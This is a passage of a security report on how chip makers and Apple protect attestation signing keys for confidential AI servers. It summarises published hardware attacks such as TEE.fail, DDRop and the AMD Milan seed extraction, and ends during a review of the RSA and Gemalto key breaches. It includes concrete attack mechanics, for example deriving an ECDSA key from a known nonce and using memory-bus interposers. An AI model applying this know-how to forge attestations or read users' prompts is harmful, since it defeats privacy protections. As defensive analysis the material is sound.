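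Such care is realistic for a root key that signs a few times a year. In the earlier example, however, each factory certifies about 20,800 chips a month. If two people each spent one minute checking every request, each would need about 347 hours a month, roughly twice a full-time job. A factory must therefore rely on automatic checks, such as proof from the chip and a quota on certificates. Anyone who can alter the software that performs these checks can bypass the quorum.

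Faulty or malicious firmware inside the HSM could leak the key even if the HSM is never connected to a network. With the signature method ECDSA, each signature uses a fresh secret number k. Anyone who learns k can calculate the private key d from one published signature:

d = (s × k − z) ÷ r

Here r and s are the two parts of the signature, z is the hash of the signed data, and the arithmetic uses remainders. If firmware chose predictable values of k, anyone who could predict them could therefore calculate the key from certificates that look normal. According to atsec, an HSM at level 3 or 4 must verify a digital signature on its own firmware. This stops an outsider from altering the firmware, but it doesn't protect against a mistake by the HSM's maker or theft of the maker's own signing key. Threshold signing across HSMs from different makers is a stronger defence, because no single device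 chooses k or holds all of d.

An issuer can make collusion harder by raising the threshold and choosing holders who don't work together. The Connectivity Standards Alliance also bars auditors from counting towards the quorum, so that the people who check the records aren't those who could misuse the key. It forbids people who hold a key share to tell outsiders that they have one, which makes it harder to know whom to bribe. IANA instead broadcasts its key ceremonies live and relies on the public to notice misconduct. Secrecy protects better against bribery by outsiders, but publicity is more useful if the organization itself is the threat.

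Backups allow an attacker to bypass the main HSM and its log. If one administrator can reach both the encrypted backup and the master key, the quorum on the main HSM protects very little. The issuer should keep the two apart, require a quorum for recovery and account for every copy, including those on retired equipment.

Compelled signing is the hardest of these to prevent. A government could order a manufacturer to certify a key that the government controls, and to keep the order secret. The manufacturer could choose credential holders so that no country has enough of them to form a quorum, but this works only if the credentials are also kept in different countries. If they are all in one building, a local court can order the company to open the boxes that hold them, just as IANA's own staff could open its boxes in an emergency. Publishing every certificate in a log that outsiders monitor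 doesn't prevent a compelled signature, but it could expose one if users' devices reject certificates missing from the log.

### What AMD, Intel and NVIDIA disclose about access

AMD's use of HSMs suggests its keys would be difficult to copy. It does not show how many people must approve a root signature, or who can change the software that sends requests to the intermediate key. Asad and colleagues list AMD's key management among the things SEV-SNP users must trust, and describe the result as "concentrated trust in one" company instead of many.

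For Intel, the accounts of its key generation facility leave the same questions open about the stored provisioning keys.

A table from NVIDIA lists where the company keeps the issuing keys for its switch trays, but not for its GPUs. It doesn't mention job roles, a quorum or an HSM. Issuers normally put those details in a certificate policy, and NVIDIA has a separate page for its policies, so the lack of these details in the table is weak evidence about how the company controls access.

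A manufacturer could disclose more without helping an attacker. The Connectivity Standards Alliance keeps the identities of people who hold key shares confidential, but issuers must show auditors a list of the people who exercise multi-person control. A chip maker could publish the size of its quorum, how many members work for other organizations and whether an outsider witnessed the key ceremony, while naming the members only to an auditor.

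## How does Apple approve each server for Private Cloud Compute?

Apple keeps adding servers to Private Cloud Compute while the keys that certify them stay offline. It certifies the servers in batches after they reach the data centre, so no factory needs an issuing key. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2025 that servers were shipping from a new factory in Houston, Texas, so production was under way during the latest year for which Apple has published an audit.

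That audit is the best public evidence about the process. It is a SOC 3 report, a short public report on an auditor's examination, under a scheme created by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The accounting firm EY signed it on 25 June 2026, and it covers May 2025 to April 2026. Apple wrote the report's description of the process, including the details of the ceremony, and EY gave an opinion on whether the controls worked.

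### From the factory to the data centre

At the factory, Apple inventories the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. Staff then seal the server and activate a tamper switch, which is meant to detect someone opening the case. An attacker who wanted to add a spying chip to the circuit board would have to get it past the people who check the images, or open the sealed case later without tripping the switch. Apple doesn't explain in its announcement what happens when the switch trips.

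Apple requires a chain of custody, which is a continuous record of who has had the hardware throughout its life. Apple inspects each server again when it arrives at the data centre. Several teams compare data from independent sources, so anyone trying to substitute a server would have to falsify more than one set of records.

An observer from outside Apple also monitors this work, according to the company's 2024 announcement of the service. The announcement doesn't name the observer or explain whether the observer can block a server's approval. EY's report doesn't mention an observer. Apple's rules require approval only from its own teams, so the observer can probably report a problem but not withhold a signature.

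### The ceremony

Once a batch of servers is ready, Apple holds a key ceremony. Its description in EY's report gives this sequence:

1. Members of three separate Apple teams form the quorum.
2. They confirm that they have an approved version of the toolkit, the software that automates most of the ceremony.
3. The toolkit runs five checks on each server.
4. Apple generates a certificate signing request for each server that has passed all five.
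5. The issuing key, which Apple keeps in offline HSMs, signs the requests.

The certificate covers keys that come from the device secret in the server's Secure Enclave. A user's device will not send a prompt to a server whose certificate it cannot validate.

A ceremony may cover thousands of servers, so the three teams approve the toolkit's results instead of examining every server themselves. Someone who could alter the toolkit or the records it uses might get a fake server certified even if all three teams were honest.

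The version check at the start is a defence against an altered toolkit, though Apple doesn't say who approves a new version. The toolkit can also run a single check on one server and print the web addresses it queried and the full responses. An auditor can then fetch the same records by hand and see whether the toolkit reported them correctly. This would not expose a false record in the database, because the auditor would fetch the same false record. Apple depends on comparing independent sources to detect false records.

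Offline signing is practical for Apple partly because the certificate covers keys that belong to the chip, while the user's device checks the server's software separately with each request. A software update should therefore not require a new certificate. AMD's certificates do depend on firmware versions, so AMD has to keep its intermediate key available. Under Apple's method, new servers cannot take requests until the next ceremony, and Apple has not published how often it holds one.

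Apple also owns the servers it certifies and can inspect each one before signing. A company that sells processors to other cloud providers usually can't do this, because it never sees the finished server.

The description doesn't name the three teams or give the number of people from each. It doesn't specify whether the HSMs enforce the three-team requirement or whether it is only a rule. It also doesn't specify whether the offline key is a root or an intermediate key, or who can reach its backups.

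### The five checks

EY's report presents the five checks in a diagram. The text sets out five things that Apple's process has to establish about a server, which may not match the checks one for one:

| What Apple has to establish | What this should keep out |
|---|---|
| The chain of custody is complete | A substitute that joined the delivery on the way |
| The server is in the same state as when it left the factory | Parts that someone added or swapped in transit |
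| The chip is authentic, untampered Apple silicon | A counterfeit, or a key pair that someone generated in ordinary software |
| The specification and configuration follow Apple's published policies | A genuine Apple chip in the wrong machine |
| The running software matches an approved release | Software that Apple has not approved for the service |

The text gives a method only for checking the software. The toolkit collects measurements of what each server is running and compares them with the approved values in a public log. Users' devices later check the same log.

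The third requirement should exclude keys generated on a laptop. Apple tests its consumer devices by having the chip prove that it has the private half of a key recorded at the factory. This test would also work for servers, but the report doesn't confirm that the toolkit uses it.

The configuration and custody requirements tie the certificate to a particular machine that Apple built for this service. A genuine Apple chip with a Secure Enclave is not enough, because millions of Macs also contain one. If Apple certified any such chip, an insider could enrol a Mac from a shop.

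Some of these checks are stronger than others against an insider. A chip can prove that it has a key, and nobody can fake that proof by altering records. Custody depends on record-keeping, and no signature can prove that a server was never left unattended in transit. The images and the tamper switch are meant to catch what the custody record misses.

### Certificates issued outside a ceremony

Anyone who could take the offline HSMs out of storage and sign a certificate with them could bypass the five checks. Apple says it has controls to confirm that the HSMs have issued no certificates outside a ceremony, but it doesn't explain how those controls work.

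One way to do this is with a counter inside the HSM that goes up by one with every signature and cannot go down. Suppose the counter stood at 41,200 when the last ceremony ended. The next quorum reads it before signing anything. If it still stands at 41,200, nobody has used the key in between. If it stands at 41,203, there are three signatures to explain. After certifying 2,000 servers, the quorum should find that the counter has risen by exactly 2,000. (An HSM's signed log could do the same job.)

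A control like this only detects misuse after it happens. The false certificate might be in use for weeks before the next ceremony exposes it, and Apple would then have to find and revoke it. The counter also wouldn't record signatures made with a backup of the key on another HSM, and the report doesn't describe how Apple accounts for its backups.

Having three teams present helps because anyone on one team who misused the key would have to hide the discrepancy from the other two.

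### Changes since the first audit period

Apple's audit page, dated July 2026, lists four SOC 3 reports. Each covers about twelve months, and Apple issues a new one every quarter, so consecutive reports overlap by about nine months. Together they run from the end of July 2024 to the end of April 2026.

The earliest, also by EY, describes almost the same process:

| | Year to July 2025 | Year to April 2026 |
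|---|---|---|
| Date signed | 4 February 2026 | 25 June 2026 |
| Time from end of period to signing | 188 days | 56 days |
| Apple teams in the quorum | Three | Three |
| Checks on each server | Five | Five |
| Outside data-centre companies | Digital Realty, Equinix, NEXTDC | The same |
| User devices listed | iPhone, iPad, Mac | Also Vision Pro and Apple Watch |

The most noticeable change is in how EY, the auditor, described its responsibility, which went from giving an opinion on management's assertion that the controls were effective in the earlier report to giving an opinion on the controls themselves in the later one. The opinion paragraph is identical in both reports except for the dates, so EY may have changed only the wording and not the work it did.

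Other edits are smaller. For example, the controls to be repeated when verifying the toolkit's behaviour were renamed from "certificate signing ceremony controls" to "provisioning ceremony controls". Neither version describes a new safeguard or the removal of an old one. The two periods also overlap in May, June and July 2025, so they are not independent evidence about two separate years.

### What the auditor's opinion supports

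EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective throughout the period, with "reasonable assurance" that Apple met its commitments. In auditing, "reasonable assurance" means high confidence but not certainty. The opinion is good evidence that Apple runs a provisioning process like the one it describes, and that an outside firm tested it over the course of a year. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA have published less about the people who control their issuing keys.

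EY's SOC 3 report is weaker evidence about any particular server. It leaves out the auditor's individual tests and their results, so readers can't tell how many ceremonies EY attended or how many servers it rechecked. If 20 servers in a batch of 2,000 had false certificates and an auditor rechecked 25 servers at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 20 would be about 22%. If only one server had a false certificate, the chance of picking it would be 1.25%. Testing the toolkit is more effective than sampling because the toolkit applies the same rules to every server, but even a perfect toolkit can accept a server with falsified records.

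Private Cloud Compute uses space in shared data centres as well as Apple's own data centres, some of which contain the facilities for issuing certificates. The opinion also excludes Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which run some of the buildings and provide physical security. EY did not test their controls, but Apple reviews separate audit reports on the three companies once a year. Apple expects them to approve access, review it every quarter and withdraw it within 24 hours when someone leaves. It also expects them to keep camera images for 90 days, so the images would probably be gone if Apple discovered after six months that someone had tampered with a server.

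This exclusion matters more for servers already in service than for the issuing key. An intruder in a shared data centre could attack a server after Apple certified it, and its certificate would stay the same. The description doesn't give the locations of the offline HSMs, but nothing in it suggests that they are in a shared building.

EY gave no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity programme or on the performance and integrity of its AI services. It also warned that controls can fail because of component flaws, supplier failures or persistent attackers with advanced methods. Such attackers are the most likely to target an issuing key.

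EY intends the report for Apple, members of Apple's Security Research Device Program and Apple's enterprise customers. Anyone else Apple allows to read it must agree not to rely on it and to give up any claims against EY. Ordinary iPhone owners, whose prompts the process protects, can read it only if Apple allows it and they accept these terms. The terms limit EY's legal liability and don't make the findings less likely to be true.

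### A public log of software, but not of servers

Apple publishes a log of measurements of the software it has approved for Private Cloud Compute, and nobody can remove a release from the log without detection. Apple promised to publish the matching software within 90 days of adding it to the log, or when the update becomes available, whichever is sooner. A user's device does not send a prompt to a server unless the server's reported software is in the log.

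Outsiders can inspect that software but can't fully trace it to its source code. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that Apple publishes only part of the code and that researchers can't rebuild the finished programs from it. They also found that the live service differed from the published code, which checks the signature on a token showing that a device may use the service. When they replaced the signature with zeros, the servers still answered, so the check seemed to be switched off. This was not a complete bypass, because they still needed a second, valid token to get in.

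The log can't show that a server is real, because a forged report could contain an approved measurement copied from the log. Users therefore depend on the provisioning process to keep false keys from getting a certificate.

Apple does not appear to publish a record of the certificates it issues to servers. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists what outsiders can examine, including software releases, the log's consistency and some source code, but it mentions no record of servers or their certificates. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published policies, captured the contents list of Apple's security guide, which has entries for hardware integrity, release transparency and the transparency log, but none for a certificate log. A chapter could still mention such a record without a heading. If there is no public record, outsiders can't count the certificates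 or notice an extra one, and they depend on Apple and its auditor to do so.

Other parts of the design limit what one false server could collect. Apple's system encrypts each request for a small group of servers, and the equipment that selects them has no information identifying the user. A false server would therefore receive a roughly random share of requests, and an attacker could not easily use it to target a particular person. It might still be able to link requests from the same device. Dittmar and colleagues found that the server processing a request receives enough token data to do this, although the tokens don't reveal whose device it is.

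Apple began using servers in Google Cloud in 2026. It announced them in June, after the audited period, and the audit describes only servers built on Apple's own chips. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) observes that the extension to Google Cloud adds independent hardware roots but also more vendors and supply chains for users to trust. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation to rest on at least two roots from independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen key should not be enough to forge an attestation. The announcement doesn't describe a three-team ceremony for these servers.

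Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. It can add entries but can't secretly change old ones. The ledger is the closest thing to a register of approved servers in Apple's public documents. Apple calls it cryptographically verifiable but doesn't say whether anyone outside the company can read it. Apple has promised an updated security guide later in 2026.

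## How have researchers obtained keys from working machines or falsified their reports?

Apple requires two independent roots to guard against someone who has stolen a key from one vendor's hardware. Research published since October 2025 shows that such a theft may require little equipment. The TEE.fail attack extracted keys from Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment, and another attack extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation keys using only software. DDRop got a genuine Intel server to sign a false report without extracting its keys.

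### TEE.fail: a key read from the memory bus

A processor keeps most of a program's working data in separate memory modules. In a TEE, the processor encrypts this data before sending it over the memory bus, the wires leading to the modules. An attacker can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot and record everything that passes, but should see only encrypted data.

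TEE.fail works because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes "yes" or "no" to one address, and an interposer records 7F, 91, 7F and 7F. The attacker can't decrypt any of these but knows that the first, third and fourth answers match. If the attacker also knows that the first answer was "no", they can work out that the full sequence is "no", "yes", "no", "no".

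*Poster*, a research summary by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes how they used this weakness to steal an Intel server's provisioning certification key (PCK), which vouches for the server's attestation key. The enclave that holds the PCK signs with ECDSA, so anyone who learns the secret number used to make a single signature can work out the key. The software processes that number a few bits at a time, and each group of bits determines which entry it reads from a table in memory. The researchers matched ciphertexts on the bus to table entries to recover the number, and then the PCK, from one signature.

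An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts, including an outdated logic analyser, which records electrical signals. The interposer can monitor only one of the server's many memory channels, so the attacker also needs control of the operating system to direct the enclave's data onto that channel. A cloud operator already has both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

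Two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory. WireTap read traffic on the memory bus, while Battering RAM interfered with memory addresses. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of their interposers at $50 to $1,000. A cloud company could reply that neither attack worked on its newer DDR5 machines. TEE.fail extended bus reading to DDR5, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6.

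### What the stolen Intel key could forge

The researchers took the PCK from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated "UpToDate", its fully trusted status, so a user's device had no reason to reject the machine. With the PCK, they could certify their own attestation key and use it to sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without a TEE. One stolen PCK was enough for both technologies because both depend on the same Intel enclave.

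They tried this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running packaged software under TDX. They ran two applications with no TEE protection, a host for programming notebooks and a web interface to a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's Confidential Computing attestation. The researchers took a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, so they did not have to steal an NVIDIA key.

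This worked because the user relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to check the GPU, and a forged CPU report can show that software as running when it isn't. Copying the GPU's report into the user-data field of the CPU's report would not prevent the attack, because someone who has stolen the PCK can fill in that field too.

Chuang and colleagues also examined BuilderNet, a TDX-based part of the Ethereum blockchain system that handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest BuilderNet operator could read secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection. Against another network, Secret, they read an application's own private key from its enclave instead of targeting Intel's keys, and this led them to the master key for the whole network. Strengthening only Intel's attestation enclaves would therefore leave other secrets exposed.

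The results on AMD's processors were narrower. On AMD's Zen 5 server chips, a feature called ciphertext hiding stops the host's software, but not a device on the bus, from seeing a virtual machine's encrypted memory. The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code takes the same time whatever the key is, which is a standard defence against eavesdropping, but this didn't protect the keys because the interposer recorded data rather than timing.

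Those keys belonged to a program in the virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system, so the researchers could not use them to forge an AMD report. But if an AI service used such a key to prove its identity to users, an operator who copied the key could presumably impersonate the service while presenting a genuine report from the real virtual machine.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel said in its announcement that the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in existing processors.

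### AMD's root seed, extracted by software alone

Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors can be carried out without an interposer or a visit to the data centre. The attacker must control the server's main software and be able to replace the firmware in its flash memory, which an administrator can often do through the server's remote-management controller. Shen and Qin tested the attack on the EPYC 7413, a Milan processor. In 2021, an earlier team had obtained the same kind of seed by disturbing the chip's power supply, which usually requires opening the case.

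The attack combines two design mistakes. One, which Shen and Qin call MilanLaunchy, is in how the boot ROM checks encrypted firmware. The boot ROM verifies AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware, then decrypts it without checking the result. Anyone who can substitute a different decryption key can therefore turn a correctly signed file into different instructions. The chip checks the decryption key using a secret shared by every Milan processor, so extracting that secret from one chip defeats the check on all of them.

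AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021, without technical details. It responded by stopping distribution of encrypted firmware for Milan and raising the bootloader's security version. Nobody can patch the boot ROM, and Milan cannot refuse an old bootloader, so an operator can still load the vulnerable one.

Shen and Qin nonetheless judge AMD's response sound on its own terms. An attacker who loads the old bootloader receives only the key material for the lowest version, and the hash chain prevents anyone from deriving the material for higher versions from it. A user's device that requires newer firmware would reject the resulting reports.

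The other mistake, BadFuse, removed that protection. Milan's boot ROM blocks reads of the fuses that hold the root seed, but code that runs later can still write to them. Burning a fuse changes the seed, and hence the attestation key, only if the fuse was not already burned, so an attacker can learn a fuse's original value by burning it and checking whether the key changes. The error correction that AMD left switched off could have exposed this tampering.

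The researchers also found a second route, and either one is enough on its own. An undocumented set of fuses makes the chip accept firmware signed with a key other than AMD's. An attacker who programs those fuses can sign firmware with the highest possible version number, 255, and that firmware receives the equivalent of the root seed.

An attacker who has the root seed can compute the VCEK for version 5 while running any firmware, so the attestation key is no longer tied to the firmware version in use. If users' devices later require version 6, the attacker can compute that key too.

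Extracting the seed by testing fuses should also destroy the chip's own identity, because the process burns every fuse in the seed and leaves the processor computing a different VCEK from the one AMD certifies. Only the attacker, and AMD if it keeps a copy, could then produce the original VCEK. An honest owner would notice that the server's reports no longer verified, but a dishonest operator would already have the seed.

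| Processors | Firmware-loading flaw | Consequence for attestation |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC Milan | Yes | Shen and Qin extracted the root seed |
| Threadripper PRO 59x5WX | Yes | None, because these workstation chips have no VCEK |
| Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations | No, because they also check the decrypted firmware | This attack does not work |

The danger for the Threadripper chips is instead that somebody in the supply chain could use the flaw to plant malicious firmware that survives a normal start-up. For the newer server chips, the table is reassuring only about whether attackers can use this flaw to run code on the secure processor. Shen and Qin studied the fuse controls on Milan, so their work doesn't establish whether later generations block writes to the seed. That question would become urgent if someone found another way to run code on a newer chip's secure processor.

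AMD learned of the firmware-loading attack on 6 January 2026 and asked the researchers to keep it confidential until 12 May. The researchers reported the fuse attack on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". Its reason was that the fuse attack depends on the firmware-loading attack, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. The researchers reproduce the reply in an appendix.

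This is a weak reason because, although the fuse attack depends on the older flaw, AMD's response to that flaw left the vulnerable bootloader usable and relied on the bootloader being unable to reach the seed. AMD can't replace the boot ROM in chips it has sold, but it could warn users that a recent version number in a Milan report is no longer good evidence that the chip runs recent firmware. AMD also can't dismiss this attack as physical, because SEV-SNP's threat model explicitly includes an operator who controls the server's software and firmware storage.

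### The dispute over Intel's fuse keys

An older claim about Intel deserves more caution. On 26 August 2024, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies announced on Twitter that he had extracted the root provisioning key for SGX, and that the root sealing key was "also compromised". An Intel processor's PCK and attestation key are derived from those two secrets, so the claim appeared to be the Intel equivalent of the later Milan extraction.

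Intel (2024) replied three days later with several objections:

- The researchers had physical access to old systems that lacked current patches and the recommended protection for their firmware storage.
- The flaws they used, some dating from 2017, affect only four families of low-power chips, and just two of those, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, support SGX. TDX is not affected.
- The extracted value was still encrypted. An attacker would have to break that encryption, and would then have the key of only one machine.

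Positive Technologies weakened the objection about encryption when it published a longer account. The account describes how the researchers extracted the key that encrypts the fuses of Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake chips, and it includes the key for each. All chips of a generation share this key, so the researchers had to extract it only once per generation.

The weakness was in how the chip's encryption circuits handled a key that firmware could use but not read. Firmware could overwrite part of the key and leave the rest in place, so the researchers could work out the key one byte at a time. For a 16-byte key, this takes at most 256 × 16 = 4,096 guesses, compared with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for guessing the whole key at once. The fault is in the hardware, so Intel can fix it only in new designs.

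This longer account leaves the argument about SGX unsettled. The fuses that Positive Technologies decrypted serve a separate security controller, the Converged Security and Management Engine. According to the same article, the processor cores store and encrypt their own root keys for SGX. The article shows that a shared encryption key gives poor protection once other defences fail, but it doesn't demonstrate a decrypted root provisioning key or a forged SGX report.

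Intel's point about individual machines is also partly right, because an attacker who has the shared key still has to obtain the encrypted fuse values from each chip. The attack has little practical importance for confidential AI in any case, because these low-power chips are not the Xeon processors that run TDX. A year later, TEE.fail did far more damage to Intel's attestation without reading any fuse values.

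### DDRop: a genuine signature on a false report

In September 2026 a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026), which describes an attack that makes key theft unnecessary. The paper lists $159 of parts for the attack's interposer, assuming a batch of ten and excluding labour and development. Someone has to install the interposer once, which takes minutes. The rest of the attack runs in software and requires control of the server's operating system and firmware.

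TEE.fail's interposer only observed memory traffic, whereas DDRop's drops selected writes to memory. The memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee freshness, so the processor can't detect when the data it reads back is out of date. If the processor overwrites an old list of permissions with an empty one and the interposer drops that write, the next read returns the old list, which decrypts correctly, and the processor acts on it.

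On an Intel server, the researchers used lost writes to give their own virtual machine access to memory that the TDX firmware should have kept from it. This memory included the firmware's record of the virtual machine's launch measurement, a fingerprint of the software it started with. The researchers replaced that measurement with one for a legitimate program. When the virtual machine then requested a report, the hardware produced a valid one containing the false measurement.

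Every check a user's device makes would succeed, even if the virtual machine were running a program that copies every prompt.

| | TEE.fail on Intel | Seed extraction on AMD Milan | DDRop on Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | None | $159 in parts |
| Physical visit | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the attacker obtains | The PCK | The root seed | No attestation key |
| Where the attacker can make false reports | On any computer | On any computer | On the altered server |

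As the last row of this table shows, DDRop is more limited than key theft in one way. An attacker who has stolen a PCK can remove the interposer and forge reports elsewhere for as long as users' devices accept the certificate. DDRop's attacker needs the altered server for each false report, so an inspection might find the board. But even a perfectly protected key does not prevent DDRop, because the hardware signs whatever its own memory contains.

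The same access allowed the researchers to attack another user's virtual machine without forging anything. Debug mode lets a server's operator read a virtual machine's memory, and TDX forbids it in normal service. Each attempt to switch it on had a 50% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts was 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The attacker could then copy the memory in readable form and restore the original settings, leaving the victim's attestation status unchanged.

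The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the debug attack worked only in TDX's default mode. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode prevents one virtual machine from usefully altering another's memory, but it doesn't prevent the false launch measurement, because the attacker changes a record encrypted under the attacker's own key. DDRop also interferes with virtual machines under AMD's SEV-SNP, but De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrate false attestation only on TDX.

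The researchers informed both manufacturers before publication. Eleven months earlier, Intel (2025) had responded to the security company Fortanix, which had described a possible attack using an interposer that replays old data. Intel said that its memory encryption was not designed to protect against this attack, WireTap or Battering RAM. In the same note, it recommended cryptographic integrity on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop's false measurement shows that this protection has limits.

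*Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP through which an attacker can also obtain valid attestation reports for a false state. Keeping interposers out would therefore not have been enough to prevent false reports. The attack changes the routing of data inside the server, so that when AMD's secure processor tries to set up the memory protections, its reads and writes go to a device that the attacker controls. The processor's start-up checks pass, but the real protections stay unset.

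### Should a private AI service exclude physical attacks?

The manufacturers' exclusion predates the attacks. In response to TEE.fail, AMD cited a table in its original SEV-SNP paper, and Intel cited its 2021 paper on servers with several processors. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, for the DDR4 attacks.

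The limit has a good engineering reason. Chuang and colleagues explain that the older version of SGX, for personal computers, had stronger encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. To detect old data, a processor has to store information about the latest version of every block. If it kept a 7-byte counter for each 64-byte block, the counters for one terabyte would occupy about 109 gigabytes. It would also have to protect the counters from replay, which adds work to every memory access.

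Confidential computing is still useful against the attacks its threat model covers. A network intruder, another customer on the same server or an administrator working remotely should be unable to read a prompt. Data centres have guards and cameras, and a company can restrict entry to its server rooms far more tightly than it can restrict access to administrator passwords.

But confidential AI services also promise that the company running the machines, which chooses the guards, can't read users' prompts. De Meulemeester and colleagues list possible attackers as technicians, contractors, people who handle equipment in transit and governments that compel access. KU Leuven (2025) said that someone with such access could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace.

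How far the exclusion of physical attacks undermines the promise depends on who has physical access to the servers. If a small AI company rents servers from a large cloud provider, its staff can't attach anything to the memory bus, so the hardware can still keep prompts from them. Users then rely on the cloud provider's physical security. If the AI company owns the servers, the excluded attacks are available to the party that users wanted protection from. The problem is worst in networks that anyone may join with a machine at home, such as some of the blockchain systems that Chuang and colleagues attacked. In those networks, the attestation report was supposed to replace trust in the operator altogether.

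Securing its own data center is also not enough for a company to prevent falsified reports. An attacker who extracts the signing key from just one of its 10,000 servers can use it to vouch for software on any computer. A key extracted from a second-hand server elsewhere works too, unless users' devices check that the report comes from a machine they expect. Intel's note suggests that platform owners identify their machines by certificate for this reason. That would block keys from outside servers, but not a key extracted from one of the owner's own.

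An outsider would still have to direct users to the wrong machine, which may be easier than it should be. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting a user to a compromised server after the user had verified a legitimate one. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp is among the affected systems.

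Intel's note says that anyone relying on a platform should understand its physical protection. Google, which reviewed the TDX firmware in 2025 and found flaws that Intel says it has since fixed, also leaves customers to decide whether a confidential environment is trustworthy enough. A bank renting servers can ask for an audit of the building, but someone typing a medical question into a phone has no practical way to do so and is unlikely to know that the hardware's guarantee stops at the memory bus. Intel's marketing does not make that limit easier to discover. In its platform security report, Intel (2026) promises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads.

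An AI company can accurately promise privacy on this hardware if it states the limit, for example that nobody can read prompts without physically tampering with a server. It then has to explain who could tamper with a server and what would stop them. Apple tries to prevent tampering with inspections and tamper switches, although users must trust Apple to use them.

Manufacturers build physical defences where customers demand them. In November 2026, Amir reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD was putting protection against physical attack into its Versal Gen 2 chips, a separate line from its EPYC server processors. But protection inside a chip would not secure the wires leading out of it. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future, and call for more research into memory encryption that can cover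 a whole server without deterministic ciphertexts.

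## What happened when companies lost signing keys or device secrets?

A break-in at a company that makes or certifies devices can expose millions of keys, whereas extracting a key from a processor exposes only that machine's key. The five cases below involve login tokens, SIM cards, PC firmware and email accounts rather than confidential AI hardware, but they are useful evidence because chip makers depend on the same controls over stored secrets, transfers and signing keys.

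### RSA: a store of device secrets

A SecurID token is a small device that shows a new six-digit login code about once a minute. It computes each code from the time and a secret number called a seed. The server that checks the code needs the same seed, so at least one copy has to exist outside the token. RSA, the manufacturer, also kept its own seed records, much as a chip maker might keep copies of device secrets.

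On 17 March 2011, RSA disclosed that intruders had taken information about SecurID. In its *Open Letter*, RSA told customers it was confident that the information "does not enable a successful direct attack" on them, though it could weaken their protection as part of a broader attack. RSA didn't say whether the intruders had stolen the seeds, the secret keys that tokens use to generate codes. Sophos, a security company, explained that anyone with a token's seed could reproduce its codes, while knowing the algorithm alone would be of little use. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) described the incident as a theft of the secret keys behind tokens that tens of millions of people used.

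Computerwoche's *Is it time for RSA to open up about SecurID hack?* points out that a thief would also have to work out which token a victim carried, out of about 40 million that RSA had shipped. This is less of an obstacle than it seems. There are a million possible six-digit codes, so a thief who sees one code on a fake login page can rule out all but about

40,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 40 tokens

A second code would almost always narrow the possibilities to one. A thief with a chip maker's stored secrets wouldn't need this step, because a forged attestation report can use the identity of any genuine chip.

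RSA could replace a seed only by replacing the token that held it. Darknet (2011), a security blog drawing on Ars Technica, reported in June 2011 that RSA was replacing tokens wholesale, which was hard to reconcile with the company's first assurance. RSA's chairman said the company had withheld the full extent of the problem because the details would have shown the attackers how to go further. But for those three months, customers had to decide how far to trust their tokens without knowing that the seeds had been stolen.

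RSA's chairman told Congress that the company had discovered the attack in progress (Coviello, 2011, *Written Testimony*). He knew of one later attack on another organization in which the stolen information appeared to have played a part, and that organization reported that the attack had failed. But RSA could count only the attacks it heard about. It also disclosed too little to establish who inside the company could read the seed records, or why it still needed them once customers had their own copies.

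### Gemalto: secrets on their way to customers

Each SIM card contains a secret key that the mobile operator also needs, so keys have to be sent between the card's manufacturer and the operator. In February 2015, The Intercept reported that the US and British intelligence agencies NSA and GCHQ had targeted Gemalto, the leading SIM manufacturer, in 2010 and 2011. According to DW's *Gemalto admits it NSA/GCHQ hack* (2015), the report relied on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

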